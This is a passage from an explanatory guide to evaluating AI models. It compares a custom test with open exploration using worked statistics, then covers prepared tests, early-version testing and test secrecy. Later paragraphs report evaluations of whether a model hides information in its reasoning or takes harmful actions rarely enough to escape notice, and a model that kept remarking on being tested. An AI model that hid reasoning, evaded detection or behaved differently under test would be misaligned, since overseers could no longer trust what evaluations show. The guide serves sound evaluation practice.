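| Chance of encountering a fault that affects 1% of long conversations | 95% | 0% | 91% |

The margin of error comes from applying the standard error formula to a model that is right 80% of the time. The chances of picking the better model assume two closely matched models, as in the earlier example where known scores explained little of the difference between them.

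For the faults, the calculation is

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of conversations or answers affected and n is the number the testers see. At about a quarter of an hour each, two people can hold and read roughly 300 conversations in five days, or 240 in four. Each is long enough to include a policy question. The 200 written questions are single messages, so they can't reveal a fault that appears only after a customer has argued for a while.

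Building a test is clearly better here for choosing a model and measuring its accuracy, but worse for discovering problems the testers hadn't thought of. They could catch some of these problems by writing longer conversations instead of single questions, but they would have time for fewer test cases and would have to foresee what customers might argue about.

The figures for exploration are probably too optimistic, because the testers have to notice a fault as well as encounter it. In one of the auditing games, experts spent 160 hours on five models and did no better than guessing. If the insurance testers notice the fault only half the times they encounter it, their chance of finding it in long conversations falls from 95% to 78%. Testers with an answer key are less likely to overlook a wrong reply. Both approaches would usually miss a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, since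 300 conversations have only a 26% chance of including it.

If exploration suggests a fault, the two follow-up days are enough to run and read 200 new conversations. If ten of them showed the fault, its estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. The testers would know how common this fault is, but not how often the model is right overall.

The company learns the least from the two days it spends on the public benchmark. If others have published both models' scores on it, running it again mainly confirms that the company's set-up works. A shortened version would confirm that just as well and leave another day for exploration.

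The custom test also becomes less precise if the testers use some of its questions to improve their prompts. The network's guide recommends keeping those questions separate from the ones used for the final score, and suggests starting with 70% to 80% for tuning. With 200 questions, that could leave only 60 for the score, which would raise the margin of error to about 10 points. The guide adds that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so a small team could tune on 40 and keep 160 for the score.

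### When a test built in advance is enough

Most of the conflict between writing questions and exploring the model disappears if the testers can write the questions before the testing period starts. In the example, they get the precision of their own questions and still have four days to explore. Writing the questions still takes five days, but if the company uses them for four new models, that is little more than a day per model. The testers will also need to update the answers when policies change.

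A test prepared in advance is especially useful when testers have access to a model for only a very short time. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a small group of customers receives a new Claude model days before everyone else and tries it on real work. A customer that already has 200 graded questions could run them the same afternoon, while one that must first decide what counts as a correct answer may still be writing its test when the model is released.

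Evaluators can also start early by testing a preliminary version of the model. AISI was considering this in 2024 but didn't know how to judge whether an early version was similar enough to the final one. It later tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the released model. Anthropic used an earlier version for a demanding test of whether the model hid information in its written reasoning, and expected similar results from the final one. Testing an early version is riskier for behaviours that developers are still changing. By the time AISI's results arrive, the developer may have retrained the model to refuse less often or mention tests less.

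Developers can prepare tests only for questions they have thought of in advance, and a prepared test can still fail on a new model. Anthropic had a test of whether a model can take harmful actions rarely enough to escape notice during testing. Opus 4.6 did so poorly that Anthropic concluded the test had not brought out the model's real ability, and it had little confidence in the results. Anthropic had no other test of this ability ready. Apollo had a similar problem when Opus 4.6 kept remarking on Apollo's tests.

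Evaluators also have to keep a reusable test secret. Every time they run it on a developer's systems, the developer could record the questions and later train on them, even by accident. AISI therefore suggests that developers guarantee not to log its tests. The insurance company has less reason to worry about this, since few developers would train a model for its policies, but its questions could contain customers' personal details.

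Finally, a prepared evaluator may not get the model at all. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW could not confirm the report, and Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. A UK government spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month. In the spring, AISI had also tested an earlier Mythos model on a simulated 32-step network attack, which the model completed in three of ten attempts. Without access to Mythos 5.1, AISI could not have repeated that test before the launch to see whether the new version was more capable.
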